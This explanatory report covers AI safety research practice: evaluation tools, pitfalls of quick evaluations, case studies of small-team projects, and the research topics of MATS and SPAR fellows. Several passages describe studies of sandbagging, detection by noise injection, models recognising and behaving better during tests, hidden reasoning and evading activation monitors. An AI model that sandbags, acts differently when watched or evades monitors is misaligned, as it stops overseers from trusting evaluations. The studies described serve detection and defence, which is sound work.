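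Maintenance became a burden. In *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding request from Arcadia Impact, the maintainers estimated that they would have only two thirds of the engineering time they needed to answer contributors promptly. Users had reported crashing tests, badly configured tools and faulty datasets, and some were redoing the checks themselves.

Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. Its *About the Register* explains that one package could no longer hold so many tests because they depended on conflicting versions of other software. Thorough checks had also put people off contributing, though they made the tests more reliable. A team now keeps an evaluation in its own public repository and asks for a listing in a register, which links to one fixed version of the code. Automatic checks confirm that this version exists, and Claude reviews whether the test can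 run, matches its description and looks safe. Inspect Evals does not require listed tests to meet its standards for validity and scoring, so a test may run without errors but measure the wrong thing.

The maintainers later restricted code submissions to pre-approved contributors, according to the package page for UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on 25 September. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it. Previously, even after the register opened, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* had still welcomed bug fixes. The notice gives no reason for the change, and the same wording appears on the page for UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November. A shortage of reviewers would be a plausible explanation, given the funding request, but the maintainers' published reasons for the register concern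 new evaluations and don't explain a limit on bug fixes.

Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the project. The change makes it easier for a small team to share an evaluation it has designed, because the old guide generally excluded individuals' tests that had been neither published nor adopted. But newcomers have lost an easy way to have experienced engineers review their code. Converting a published test was a well-defined task, and one contributor quoted in the funding request said the reviews had helped them learn.

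### Other tools

EleutherAI's lm-eval is a good choice for running many established tests on open-weight models, especially tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. Inspect is more convenient for conversations, agents and sandboxes. If a team repeats each question, Inspect averages the scores by default, while lm-eval uses only the first score and ignores the rest unless the team changes a setting listed in lm-evaluation-harness's *Scoring and Metrics*.

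Petri automates more of the work. One model, the auditor, puts the model under test into different situations, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts for behavior such as deception, flattery or willingness to help with harmful requests. Anthropic had used Petri to check its models since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and donated it to Meridian Labs in May 2026, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*. Bloom, a related tool that works with Petri, generates more in-depth tests of a particular behavior.

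These tools can find behavior that the team didn't think to test. But the auditor's later messages depend on the model's earlier replies, so two models may face quite different conversations, which weakens a paired comparison. A sensible order is to explore with Petri, pick one surprising behavior, and then write a fixed set of questions about it in Inspect.

### How quick evaluations go wrong

The statistics above assume that every answer is scored correctly and that the test measures what the team intended. If either assumption is false, a larger dataset won't fix the problem.

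Even well-known datasets contain wrong answers. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, found many mislabeled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. If 10 of the team's 200 answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. The easiest check is to run two strong models and look up the answer to every question on which they agree with each other but not with the key.

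Model graders make mistakes too. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. A model with a true score of 80% gets

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 80.4%,

so the errors almost cancel out. A model with a true score of 40% gets 45.2%. The grader would then shrink a real gap of 40 points to about 35, even though it seemed accurate on the stronger model. In Inspect, the model under test also grades its own answers by default, so a comparison of two models would use two different graders. The team should name one grader for both and mark perhaps 100 replies by hand, including some from the weaker model. It can also use several graders, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Multiple Scorers* explains how to take their most common mark or keep each one. Disagreement between them is a useful warning, but graders that agree may share the same mistake.

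Weak prompting makes a model look less capable, or less flawed, than it is. In AuditBench, giving a model varied text openings to continue exposed its planted flaw more often than ordinary chat did. For agents, compute limits matter too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *More compute, more capability* that raising the usual limits changes both agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. These effects matter most when a low score would be reassuring, as in a test of cyberattack skills. A team should try several prompts and larger limits on a few practice questions until the score stops rising, then report the settings and give each model the same amount of effort. Abbas and colleagues chose not to tune prompts for each model, which keeps comparisons simple but may favor models that suit the standard prompt.

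A published question may be in a model's training data together with its answer, which would raise the model's score. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a wider margin on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones. Leaks are one possible explanation, but the two groups of tests may also measure different skills. A team can keep a random quarter of its questions private and compare the scores on the two parts. Without random selection, the private questions may be harder. Sending private questions to a company's interface reveals them to that company, so the safest comparison uses new questions each time.

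A test is saturated when most models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. In 2025, Bowyer and colleagues considered many large tests of school-level knowledge largely saturated. In their own example, a 20-question test of tool use, some error bars shrank to zero, which happens only when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. A team can avoid saturation by first trying the questions on its strongest and weakest models and replacing those that both always get right. A perfect score on a safety test is still informative if the team reports the uncertainty. By the Wilson interval, a model that misbehaves in none of 200 conversations could still misbehave in up to about 2% of similar ones.

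Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user. The evaluation of objections is vulnerable to this because few people ask a trivia question and then object in the same words 200 times. The Institute offers scanners for Inspect that use a language model to read each conversation after a run and flag signs of recognition, such as remarks about being tested. The team can compare the flagged conversations with the rest. A scanner finds nothing if the model recognizes the test without mentioning it, so a second version of the test should look more like ordinary use. For example, the question could come up while the model is helping someone edit a school worksheet, with the objection phrased differently each time. If the model gives up right answers much more often in that version, the original score was probably too favorable, although the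 new setting may have changed the behavior for other reasons.

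## How small teams got from a question to a result

A team with a model, a library and a worked example can run its first experiment within hours. Reaching a result worth publishing has then taken from a weekend to about a year.

### Nanda's timetable for newcomers

Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens and now mentors a MATS stream, advises newcomers to start doing research before they feel ready. His September 2025 timetable allows at most a month for the basics, which include writing a small language model from scratch and learning to use patching, probes and released autoencoders. One exercise is to compute a difference-in-means direction from 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, add it to the model's activations during generation, and have another model rate how cheerful the answers are.

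The newcomer then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. These are for practice, so they don't need to be original. Nanda suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and says it is fine to drop a problem after two or three dead ends. After these practice projects, the newcomer works in sprints of one to two weeks and, by default, switches projects at the end of each unless the current one looks really promising.

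On this schedule, a full-time beginner starts the first serious sprint after six to eight weeks. A ten-week fellowship would leave that beginner only two to four weeks for the main project, so fellows who already know the basics have a large advantage.

Nanda also wrote a shorter guide for a mechanistic interpretability hackathon that Apart Research held in early 2023. He tells participants to pick a problem from his list of 200, copy code from a TransformerLens demonstration into a free online notebook, and look up concepts only when they get stuck. One type of project requires almost no programming. Participants read the passages that most activate a neuron, guess what it responds to, and test the guess on new text. Nanda warns that tiny artificial models often contain interesting patterns that have no counterpart in real ones.

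### A weekend on "a" and "an"

Joseph Miller, an AI engineer working on alignment, and Clement Neo, a third-year undergraduate, won that hackathon. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, they ask how a model correctly predicts "an" instead of "a" before it has written the next word. They gave up on GPT-2 small because they couldn't find a prompt that made "an" its top prediction. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, gave "an" a probability of 64% after a passage that ended "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". When they changed "apple" to "lemon", it predicted "a".

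They copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, first for whole layers and then for single neurons. One neuron in layer 31 restored 50% of the original preference for "an". The whole MLP containing it restored 49%, so its other neurons contributed nothing overall. The two then ran the model on about ten million tokens of other text and found that it predicted "an" more often when the neuron was more active.

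The pair submitted their report 93 seconds before the deadline. Its submission page, *We Discovered An Neuron*, shows that it ranked first for reproducibility (4.4) but eleventh for generality (2.8). Nanda, one of the judges, found the patching convincing but the other evidence weaker. For example, the pair had reversed the neuron's activation in a test that should have set it to zero, and he thought the reversal might break the model in unrelated ways.

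In their longer write-up, the researchers look for other neurons that each predict a single word. A promising one for "though" turned out to predict "however" as well. They also admit that they don't fully know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". They found a neuron that carries out the choice, but did not find out how the model works out that the next word will start with a vowel.

### Twenty hours on a board game

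Othello-GPT is a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its only input is lists of moves, but Li's team found that it keeps track of the pieces on the board. A small neural network trained on the model's activations misclassified only 1.7% of the squares, while linear probes misclassified 20.4%. If the model stored the board in a form that linear probes can't read, the many interpretability methods that look for simple directions could miss it.

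In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes reaching a different conclusion in about 20 hours. He didn't know Othello, so he started by playing it for up to an hour. He then patched between similar games and looked at individual neurons, and found one with an odd pattern. It responded when one particular square was white and another was black on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colors on even-numbered moves.

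The model predicts the moves of both players, so Nanda guessed that it records "my piece" and "opponent's piece" instead of black and white. This would explain why the earlier linear probes had failed. If the model stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", a black piece is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The values for each color then average to zero across all moves, so a linear probe looking for black pieces would find no consistent signal. When Nanda trained a probe only on one player's moves, it was almost perfect. When he flipped the model's record of a square along the probe's direction, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

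Nanda calls this last test the weakest part of the work, because he tried it on only a few examples and it needed some adjustment. He also thinks he was lucky. The 20 hours don't include the write-up, which took much longer, or the years in which he learned the methods and wrote the library. They also don't include training the model. Li had released the weights, data and code, and Nanda writes that the project would have been impossible without them.

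Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) published the result at a workshop that December. Wattenberg had been an author of the original study. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate team built on Nanda's post and found that changing the linear representation at certain layers affected the model's next move. This supports the part of his work that Nanda had tested least.

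### A detection method that a government tested

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tried to detect sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but it can raise a sandbagging model's score if it disrupts the tendency to fail before it disrupts the ability to answer.

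Cameron Tice entered the field through an Apart hackathon, according to the donation appeal *How Apart Research would use marginal funding* (JaimeRV, 2025). The first version of the paper appeared in December 2024, and Tice and colleagues published it about a year later at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Neo, from the "an" project, had become a co-author by then. In *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, someone on the ARENA course reproduced the main effect with a different model, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a set of school mathematics questions. The noise raised the score with some random seeds but not with others.

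The British government's AI Security Institute then included noise in a comparison of ten detection methods, which it announced in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* describes noise as unreliable and surprisingly compute-intensive. Noise had a much weaker effect on the Institute's models, which researchers had trained to sandbag, than on models that were simply told to.

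Apart counts both the Institute and Anthropic among the users of this work, but the appeal doesn't explain what Anthropic did with it. Its other examples of influence suggest that experts noticed the work, but they don't show that anyone changed a model or a rule because of it. DarkBench, a test for manipulative behavior in chatbots, earned a talk at the ICLR 2025 conference, as did only the top 1.8% of accepted papers. According to JaimeRV, it also led the EU AI Office to invite Apart's chief executive at the time to give technical help with tests of manipulation. Another team delivered a critique of Meta's cybersecurity tests to Meta's staff.

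### A trend that later studies did not support

Models that recognize a test may behave better during it, so researchers have tried to detect this recognition in the models' activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B that could separate test prompts from ordinary ones (*Probing and Steering LLM Evaluation Awareness*). In September 2025, nine researchers, some independent and others at universities and companies, extended the work to 15 open-weight models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used the earlier team's prompts and method, and needed about 30 hours on H200 processors.

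Chaudhary, Su and colleagues' *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' recognition of being tested follows a power law, in which multiplying a model's size by some factor always multiplies its recognition score by another fixed factor. According to the abstract, this would make it possible to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models. But the team left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because they suspected that these models had seen some test questions during training. An appendix shows that Qwen did not follow the trend.

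Manek (2026), working alone, used TransformerLens to test 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The probe scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, did not rise steadily with model size. In Qwen, they rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and were 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, they fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the test questions and found no sign of it.

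With 400 questions, chance typically moves such a score by nearly 0.03. Some of the changes in Qwen could therefore be noise, but the drop of 0.17 in Gemma is too large to be explained that way. Both studies also report each model's best layer, chosen on the same questions that produced the score. This favors models with more layers, because each extra layer is another chance for a high score by luck. Apart from Qwen, Manek tested different models from the original 15. The results therefore show that the power law isn't universal, but not that the original measurements were wrong.

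In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) questioned what such probes detect. She trained one on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with exam questions as examples of tests and real chat requests as examples of ordinary use. She had a language model rewrite chat requests as exam-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these as tests, but none of the test items written as casual conversation. It had apparently learned to detect the format of an exam.

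When Devbunova trained a probe on both formats in both situations, the first error fell to 7.2% and the probe recognized all of the casual test items. But those items all came from one set of dialogues, so even this probe may have relied on their style. Her study covers one model and uses different training prompts from those of Chaudhary and colleagues, so it gives reason for caution about the method but does not directly replicate their experiment.

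The free models kept costs low for both the original study and the work that challenged it. Devbunova ran all her experiments on a single A100, which rents for about two dollars an hour. But the first challenge came six months after the original paper, long after a ten-week fellowship would have ended. A team can run this kind of check before it publishes by rewriting some of its prompts in another format.

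A MATS team planted the behavior it wanted to study. Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents saying that it adds type hints (short notes about the kind of data a program uses) during tests but not in ordinary use. The team could then count type hints to see whether the model was acting as if it were in a test. Adding a direction to the model's activations made it act as if it were in ordinary use, even during a test. The paper, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, appeared at ICLR 2026.

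Other researchers soon built on it. In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua found evidence that models can recognize a test without mentioning it. Their project came from the exploration phase of Nanda's own MATS stream. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built probes in the same way for six open-weight models from several developers.

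### How many projects produce something

Most of these projects are well documented because they succeeded. Few people write up a project that went nowhere, so newcomers can learn little about their own chances from the success stories. Figures from the programs are more useful, but only if the reader knows which people are included.

| Program | People counted | Output |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programs | 72 alumni who answered a survey, 46% of the total | 68% had published alignment research |
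| MATS extension, April to July 2024 | 36 fellows, with 16 and 18 answers to two surveys | About 75% published in some form |
| MATS, two latest groups in the 2025 survey | 15 and 18 alumni | 40% and 33% had published since MATS |
| Apart hackathons, to November 2025 | More than 5,000 participants | 485 reports |
| Apart fellowship, to November 2025 | 105 fellows | 22 peer-reviewed papers |

The 75% comes from MATS's review of its four-month extension and counts blog posts and code as well as papers. The review is inconsistent about the share of fellows with a peer-reviewed paper. In one place, it reports that 57% of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all fellows. In another, it reports that 57% of all fellows published a peer-reviewed paper. Only 16 and 18 of the 36 fellows answered the surveys, so it is also unclear whether the 75% describes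 the whole group.

These fellows had passed two rounds of selection, first for the main program and then for the extension, which accepted 72% of the 50 fellows who applied. They had also already worked for ten weeks. Many said that they were just gaining momentum at that point and were far from having publishable results. The 75% is therefore a success rate for selected people after roughly six months, and a ten-week program should expect a lower rate.

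Voluntary surveys probably overstate success, because people who are proud of their work are more likely to answer. If 68% of the 46% of early alumni who answered MATS's survey had published, that is 31% of all early alumni. The true rate would be 31% if nobody else had published and 85% if everybody else had. "Published" is also a low bar, since the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum.

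In the 2025 MATS survey, the latest groups of fellows had lower publication rates, but they had also had the least time to publish. That difference doesn't mean that fellows were getting worse. Of the 20 respondents from an earlier group, 75% had published.

Apart's figures are lower because anyone can join a hackathon and the program is designed to lose most people along the way. Even if each of the 22 papers came from a different hackathon report, fewer than one report in twenty led to a paper. The Studio lasts four to six weeks and the fellowship four to six months, so going from a weekend project to a paper takes at least five months.

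SPAR (2025) announced more than 45 projects by over 160 researchers at the end of a three-month round. All of these projects reached a presentation, but the count doesn't show how many led to a paper or had results that held up afterward.

### What the tools contributed

Fellows in the MATS extension praised TransformerLens and its tutorials, and described Inspect as a good starting point for evaluations. Most had no serious problems with documentation. They had more trouble with research methods and technical details of machine learning. In one case, new fellows were extending the work of a former fellow they didn't know. MATS estimates that an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

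Early MATS alumni also valued their mentors and peers highly. In the survey of the first four programs, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. 78% said their publications possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. Alumni can only guess what would have happened otherwise, but their answers suggest that free software alone would not have been enough for many of them.

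The evidence is less clear on whether programs mainly teach skills or provide credentials. The 2025 survey reports that alumni credited connections and credentials more often than skills, but its table lists improved skills first, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three total 75 mentions, but one person could account for three of them. In the earlier survey, MATS asked alumni who had got past the first round of a job application how the program had helped. Skills again came first, with 49%, compared with 38% for credentials that employers could recognize.

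Selection makes all these effects harder to measure. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS program, and many of those admitted would probably have done good work elsewhere. The free tools make such projects possible for people without a laboratory, but they can't explain why those admitted publish more than the applicants MATS rejected, because both groups can download the same software.

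Funding matters more when a project needs human participants than when it needs only software. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) began in SPAR's autumn 2025 round and recruited paid participants online for an experiment. The authors write that SPAR funded the project and helped with recruiting, and that the project would not have existed without it. The paper came out in May 2026, well after a three-month round would have ended.

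### Coding agents and the new bottleneck

The same authors used language models to help write code, make tables and edit the text, as is now normal for small teams. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his MATS fellows from early that year had been strikingly better than those from six months before, and he attributed a good part of the difference to better language models. But the two groups were different people, so selection may explain some of the improvement.

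How much time an agent saves depends on how much of the project is coding. If coding takes a fraction s of the time and the agent makes it k times as fast, the project takes

(1 − s) + s/k

of its original time. Suppose half of a ten-week project is coding and an agent does it five times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 of the time, or six weeks. Even an infinitely fast programmer would leave five weeks of choosing a question, interpreting results and writing. In the Othello project, Nanda spent about four hours of the 20 on charts, which an agent could now make in minutes. The decisive step was to notice what a strange neuron had in common with the rules of the game.

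Agents can also take over research tasks beyond coding. *SplatLab* (2026) describes a system for research on 3D Gaussian splatting, a method for building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The system reads papers, reproduces an earlier result, proposes a change, trains and tests it, and writes the manuscript. Its developers report that it does in days what takes a graduate student months, and that each manuscript improved on the result the system had reproduced. They conclude that the supply of graphics processors, rather than researchers' time, now limits the pace of the work.

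Safety research may not speed up as much, because progress in it is harder to score. *SplatLab* can score its images by comparing them with real photographs. A probe also has a score, but Devbunova's first probe identified 98.8% of exam questions as tests and had learned the wrong thing, the format of the questions. An agent that only tried to raise that score would have reported a success. Someone had to suspect the problem and design a test that could prove it. Agents may learn to do this reliably too, but until they do, a team that produces results faster will need to spend more of its time checking them.

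Program organizers may be short of people. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes how a political scientist prepared the event in six weeks with a good deal of help from AI tools, which cost $329. The hub cost about $3,430, or $310 for each finished report, and 179 people applied. The organizer concludes that the main limit was the unpaid hours spent on outreach, mentoring and following up, rather than talent or money. The organizer is also asking for funding to do this work full-time, and so has a reason to stress the point, but the conclusion fits what MATS alumni said about the value of mentors.

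*SplatLab* describes two further problems. Reviewers used to a human pace may not keep up with so many papers, and agents may take over the simple projects on which beginners learn. Nanda's throwaway projects of one to five days are this kind of work. Newcomers can still do them for practice, but a finished mini-project is now weaker evidence that its author can do research alone.

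## What short programs worked on, 2023 to 2026

The records for MATS and SPAR are detailed enough to show how their projects were divided among research areas. Interpretability was the largest area at MATS in the winter of 2023–24, with 44% of fellows' research. Its share was lower in every later round for which it is known, but it didn't fall steadily. Evaluations made up between a tenth and a third of the work, depending on the round and the definition. Oversight and control grew the most at MATS. This area studies how people can supervise capable models and how to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to.

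The table lists each figure and what it counts. The last two rows cover the wider field. A dash means there is no figure.

| Program or group | What the figures count | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | Governance and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | Final projects | About 20%, mechanistic only | About 33%, with demonstrations | — | — |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Final talks | 52% (37% mechanistic) | — | — | — |
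| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 18%, with demonstrations | 17% | — |
| MATS, summer 2024 | Fellows' research, as planned | 35% | 17%, with demonstrations | 27% | — |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 71 posters | 11 (15%) | 14 (20%) | 21 (30%) | 8 (11%) |
| MATS, winter 2026 | 54 posters | 17 (31%) | 6 (11%) | 13 (24%) | 8 (15%) |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 34 empirical streams | 8 (24%) | 11 (32%), dangerous capabilities | 13 (38%) | — |
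| SPAR, spring 2026 | 137 projects, often in several areas | 19 (14%), mechanistic only | 20 (15%) | 16 (12%) | About 45 (33%) |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 papers, one area each | 657 (28%) | 55 (2%), dangerous capabilities | 173 (7%) | 26 (1%) |
| Technical safety staff, 2025 | 604 full-time equivalents | 122 (20%) | 100 (17%) | 11 (2%), control only | — |

The table leaves out weekend hackathons. Apart Research sets themes for its events, such as interpretability in early 2023 and biosecurity in April 2026, so a count of hackathon reports by subject would mostly reflect the organizers' choices.

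### MATS from 2023 to early 2025

Interpretability's share of the work in the winter of 2023–24 depends on what is counted. It accounted for roughly 8 of the 23 mentors (35%), 44% of fellows' research, and 52% of the final talks. These figures can all be right because some mentors take many more fellows than others, and the talks figure includes any talk that featured interpretability, even if the project was mainly about something else.

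One mentor had ten of that winter's 63 fellows, or 16%. If a mentor with that many fellows joins or leaves, the mix of subjects changes as much as it did between some rounds in the table, even if nobody else changes subject.

About a fifth of the final projects in summer 2023 involved mechanistic interpretability, compared with 37% of the talks the following winter. This apparent jump is hard to interpret because projects and talks are different units, and 16 of the 23 winter mentors were new to the program. The share of evaluations seems to have fallen, from a third of projects to 18% of fellows' research. Both figures include demonstrations that a model can behave dangerously, so tests in the narrower sense made up a smaller share in both rounds.

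For summer 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability from 44% to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%, while keeping evaluations almost level. It based these plans on the mentors then available. By one outside count, about 11 of the 39 mentors listed for that summer (28%) worked on interpretability, down from 35% the previous winter. The program also grew to about 90 fellows, according to MATS, and took on at least four governance mentors. At that size, the planned 35% would still have meant slightly more fellows in interpretability than before, about 32 compared with 28.

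The reduction continued in the winter of 2024–25. From 87 mentor applicants, MATS accepted relatively few interpretability researchers and relatively many who worked on evaluations or on oversight and control. MATS describes this as a deliberate rebalancing. The mix of fellows shifted less than the mix of mentors, because the accepted interpretability mentors took on more fellows on average than the other mentors did.

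### The posters of 2025 and 2026

MATS fellows present their work on posters at the end of each round. For summer 2025, MATS (2025) listed 71 posters by research track. Interpretability was third with 11, behind oversight and control with 21 and evaluations with 14. Its share of fellows was nearly the same as its share of posters, with 16 of the 98 fellows named on interpretability posters.

Half a year later, interpretability was the largest category again. Of the 54 posters MATS (2026) listed for winter 2026, 17 were under interpretability, 13 under oversight and control, and 6 under evaluations. Interpretability's share had risen from 15% to 31%, and the share for evaluations had fallen from 20% to 11%.

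Part of this change probably comes from how projects were labeled. The winter 2026 list's description of interpretability begins with work on whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, including tests that show where monitoring this reasoning fails. In summer 2025, five posters on similar questions were listed elsewhere, three under oversight and control and two under evaluations. One was about whether models can hide their reasoning on purpose, and another was about measuring how training affects the ability to monitor it. Moving all five to interpretability would raise its summer 2025 share to 23%, which would account for almost half of the apparent rise.

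The tracks also don't separate projects that use a model's activations from those that don't. One interpretability poster from summer 2025 used ordinary language-model programs to find biases in reward models, which score answers during training. A poster in the evaluations track used probes and steering to study how a model represents itself, and one in oversight and control tested whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. The number of projects that need TransformerLens or a similar library could therefore be higher or lower than the number of interpretability projects.

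Some fellows built tools. Two automated evaluation tools, Petri and Bloom, appeared on posters in summer 2025. According to the Petri poster, researchers would be able to test an idea about a model's behavior in 10 to 20 minutes instead of spending weeks building an environment for it. If projects like these succeed, each one can make dozens of later evaluations easier, a benefit that a count of projects doesn't measure.

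### Summer 2026 and an unsigned analysis

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, from an analysis of how MATS chose its fellows, covers 34 streams for summer 2026. It lists 8 on interpretability, 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, 13 on AI control and oversight, 2 on security and 1 miscellaneous. The total is 35 because one stream is counted under both interpretability and control.

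The front page of the MATS analysis, dated 10 May 2026, lists no author or publisher. The analysis draws on application records, mentors' private evaluations of fellows and an alumni survey, and it recommends how to choose the autumn 2026 cohort. Only MATS, or someone working with its permission, is likely to have had all this material. It is therefore reasonable to treat the analysis as MATS's own, but not as a statement MATS has publicly endorsed.

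It also contains at least one mistake. According to the written conclusions, control and oversight streams strongly disfavor applicants with high mathematics scores, but the table of results shows a small positive effect. The mistake doesn't affect the number of streams, which is easier to get right than a statistical model. Sorting the streams required some judgment, and three of the 11 evaluation streams were borderline, including one on biological risk, security and safeguards and one that combined evaluations with control and monitoring. If all three went elsewhere, evaluations would have 8 streams, the same number as interpretability.

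The analysis excludes Nanda's stream, because he selects his fellows separately, and three others that had dropped out. Adding Nanda's would raise interpretability's share only from 8 of 34 streams to 9 of 35, though it could change the number of fellows more if his stream was bigger than most. The analysis also covers only streams that recruited from the empirical track, so it leaves out anyone working purely on policy or theory.

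Of the 804 people who reached the last stage, 604 applied to at least one interpretability stream, 699 to at least one evaluation stream and 627 to at least one control stream. Most of them must have applied in more than one area, so these counts are weak evidence of which area people preferred. Interpretability streams put 41 applicants on a ranked list, compared with 60 for evaluation streams and 59 for control streams.

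A separate count covers the whole program, but its categories are much broader. In MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 107 of the 126 people who received offers had chosen the empirical track on their application, and the other 19 (15%) had not. Theory was chosen by 36, technical governance by 20, and policy and strategy by 17. These groups overlap considerably because applicants could choose several tracks. The count doesn't show which kind of work people were finally offered.

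Interpretability, evaluations and control all fall within that one empirical track. The older system gave each its own track, or combined control with oversight. MATS's *Stream overview* also uses the broad label, alongside others such as theory, biosecurity and systems security. Anyone who wants to extend the table to later rounds will have to read each stream's description and sort the streams by hand.

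The MATS figures don't support a precise trend, because they variously count talks, fellows' research, posters and streams, and the boundaries between areas changed. They do support two rougher conclusions. Interpretability had an unusually large share in the winter of 2023–24, which MATS considered too large, and no later figure matches it. Oversight and control had 17% that winter and between 24% and 38% in every later count. That rise is too large and consistent to come only from changes in labels.

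### SPAR's wider spread

SPAR had a different mix of projects. In announcing its spring 2026 round, it counted about 58 projects in alignment, evaluations and control together, about 45 in policy and governance, about 21 in security, 18 in mechanistic interpretability, 11 in biosecurity, 7 in the philosophy of AI and 6 in AI welfare. The counts total 166, more than the round's 137 projects, because many projects belong to more than one area.

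In the full list that SPAR published, 19 projects have the tag "mechanistic interpretability", one more than in the announcement, but only 7 of them have no other tag. For example, an Apollo Research project that looks for early signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, is also tagged as evaluations and AI control. Mechanistic interpretability made up 5% of the round if only the 7 projects are counted, and 14% if all 19 are.

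The number of evaluations projects also depends on the definition. Twenty projects have the tag "evaluations", and including a second tag, "behavioral evaluation of LLMs", brings the total to 30. Mechanistic interpretability and evaluations together account for 43 of the 137 projects (31%) under the wider definition and 36 (26%) under the narrower one. Under either definition, more than two thirds of the round's projects were outside the two areas that the free tools serve best.

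Many of the other projects need no model. One would work out how to monitor the production of AI chips if countries agreed to halt AI development. Another would compare the screening of synthetic DNA orders with older controls on explosives and drug ingredients. A third would study how Japan's samurai lost their position after 1868, and what this suggests about people gradually losing influence to AI. Like the projects on a model's internals, all were meant to fit into three months of part-time work.

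Policy was already a large part of SPAR before that round. SPAR reported 46 projects in total in spring 2025 and more than 80 that autumn. Over 30 of the autumn projects were on AI policy, a share that SPAR said it had substantially increased. That share was about 38%, compared with about 33% in spring 2026. The autumn figures are only lower limits, so the difference in share may not be real, but the number of policy projects clearly grew.

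MATS and SPAR differed in size and had very different mixes of topics, though they recruit from much the same pool of newcomers and their technical participants can download the same free software. Governance made up a third of SPAR's projects, while MATS had 8 governance posters in each of the two rounds with a full list, or 11% and 15% of posters.

### Papers and staff in the wider field

If short programs did an unusual amount of interpretability or evaluation work, their mix of topics should differ from the field's. Published papers and staffing each give a rough measure of the field's mix.

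For the first, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, from 2019 to mid-2026. It classified 2,328 of them as AI safety and assigned each to a single area. Interpretability was the largest area, with 657 papers (28%). The next largest were alignment training (457), which is meant to give models the intended goals and behavior, and adversarial robustness (298), which protects models from deliberately misleading inputs. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

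The other relevant areas were much smaller: 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, 27 on agent foundations, 26 on policy and governance, and 9 on control. Some of these figures are low because of how the categories are defined. MATS has a single track for oversight and control, so a fair comparison adds the 164 papers on scalable oversight (supervising models more capable than their supervisors), for a total of 173 papers, or 7%. Another 286 papers were about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. A small team might well call this evaluation, and counting it that way would raise evaluations from 2% to 15%.

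The count covers only technical conferences, and someone with a proposal for an international treaty would normally publish it elsewhere. It also excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research first appears and many projects from short programs end up. We can therefore infer little about how many people work on control from the nine papers counted over eight years.

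Short programs contributed only a small part of this literature. MATS was the main organization on 48 papers, more than any other. About 600 of the safety papers, roughly a quarter, had any link to a known safety organization, program or funder. The rest came from researchers outside that community, so fellows can't have written most of the interpretability papers.

The second measure is full-time staff, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated at about 600 in technical safety research and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The analysis assigns each technical organization one category. Among organizations still active, those labeled interpretability had 122 staff, evaluations 100, control 11 and agent foundations 8. The agent foundations figure excludes the ten people listed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's group, which closed in 2024.

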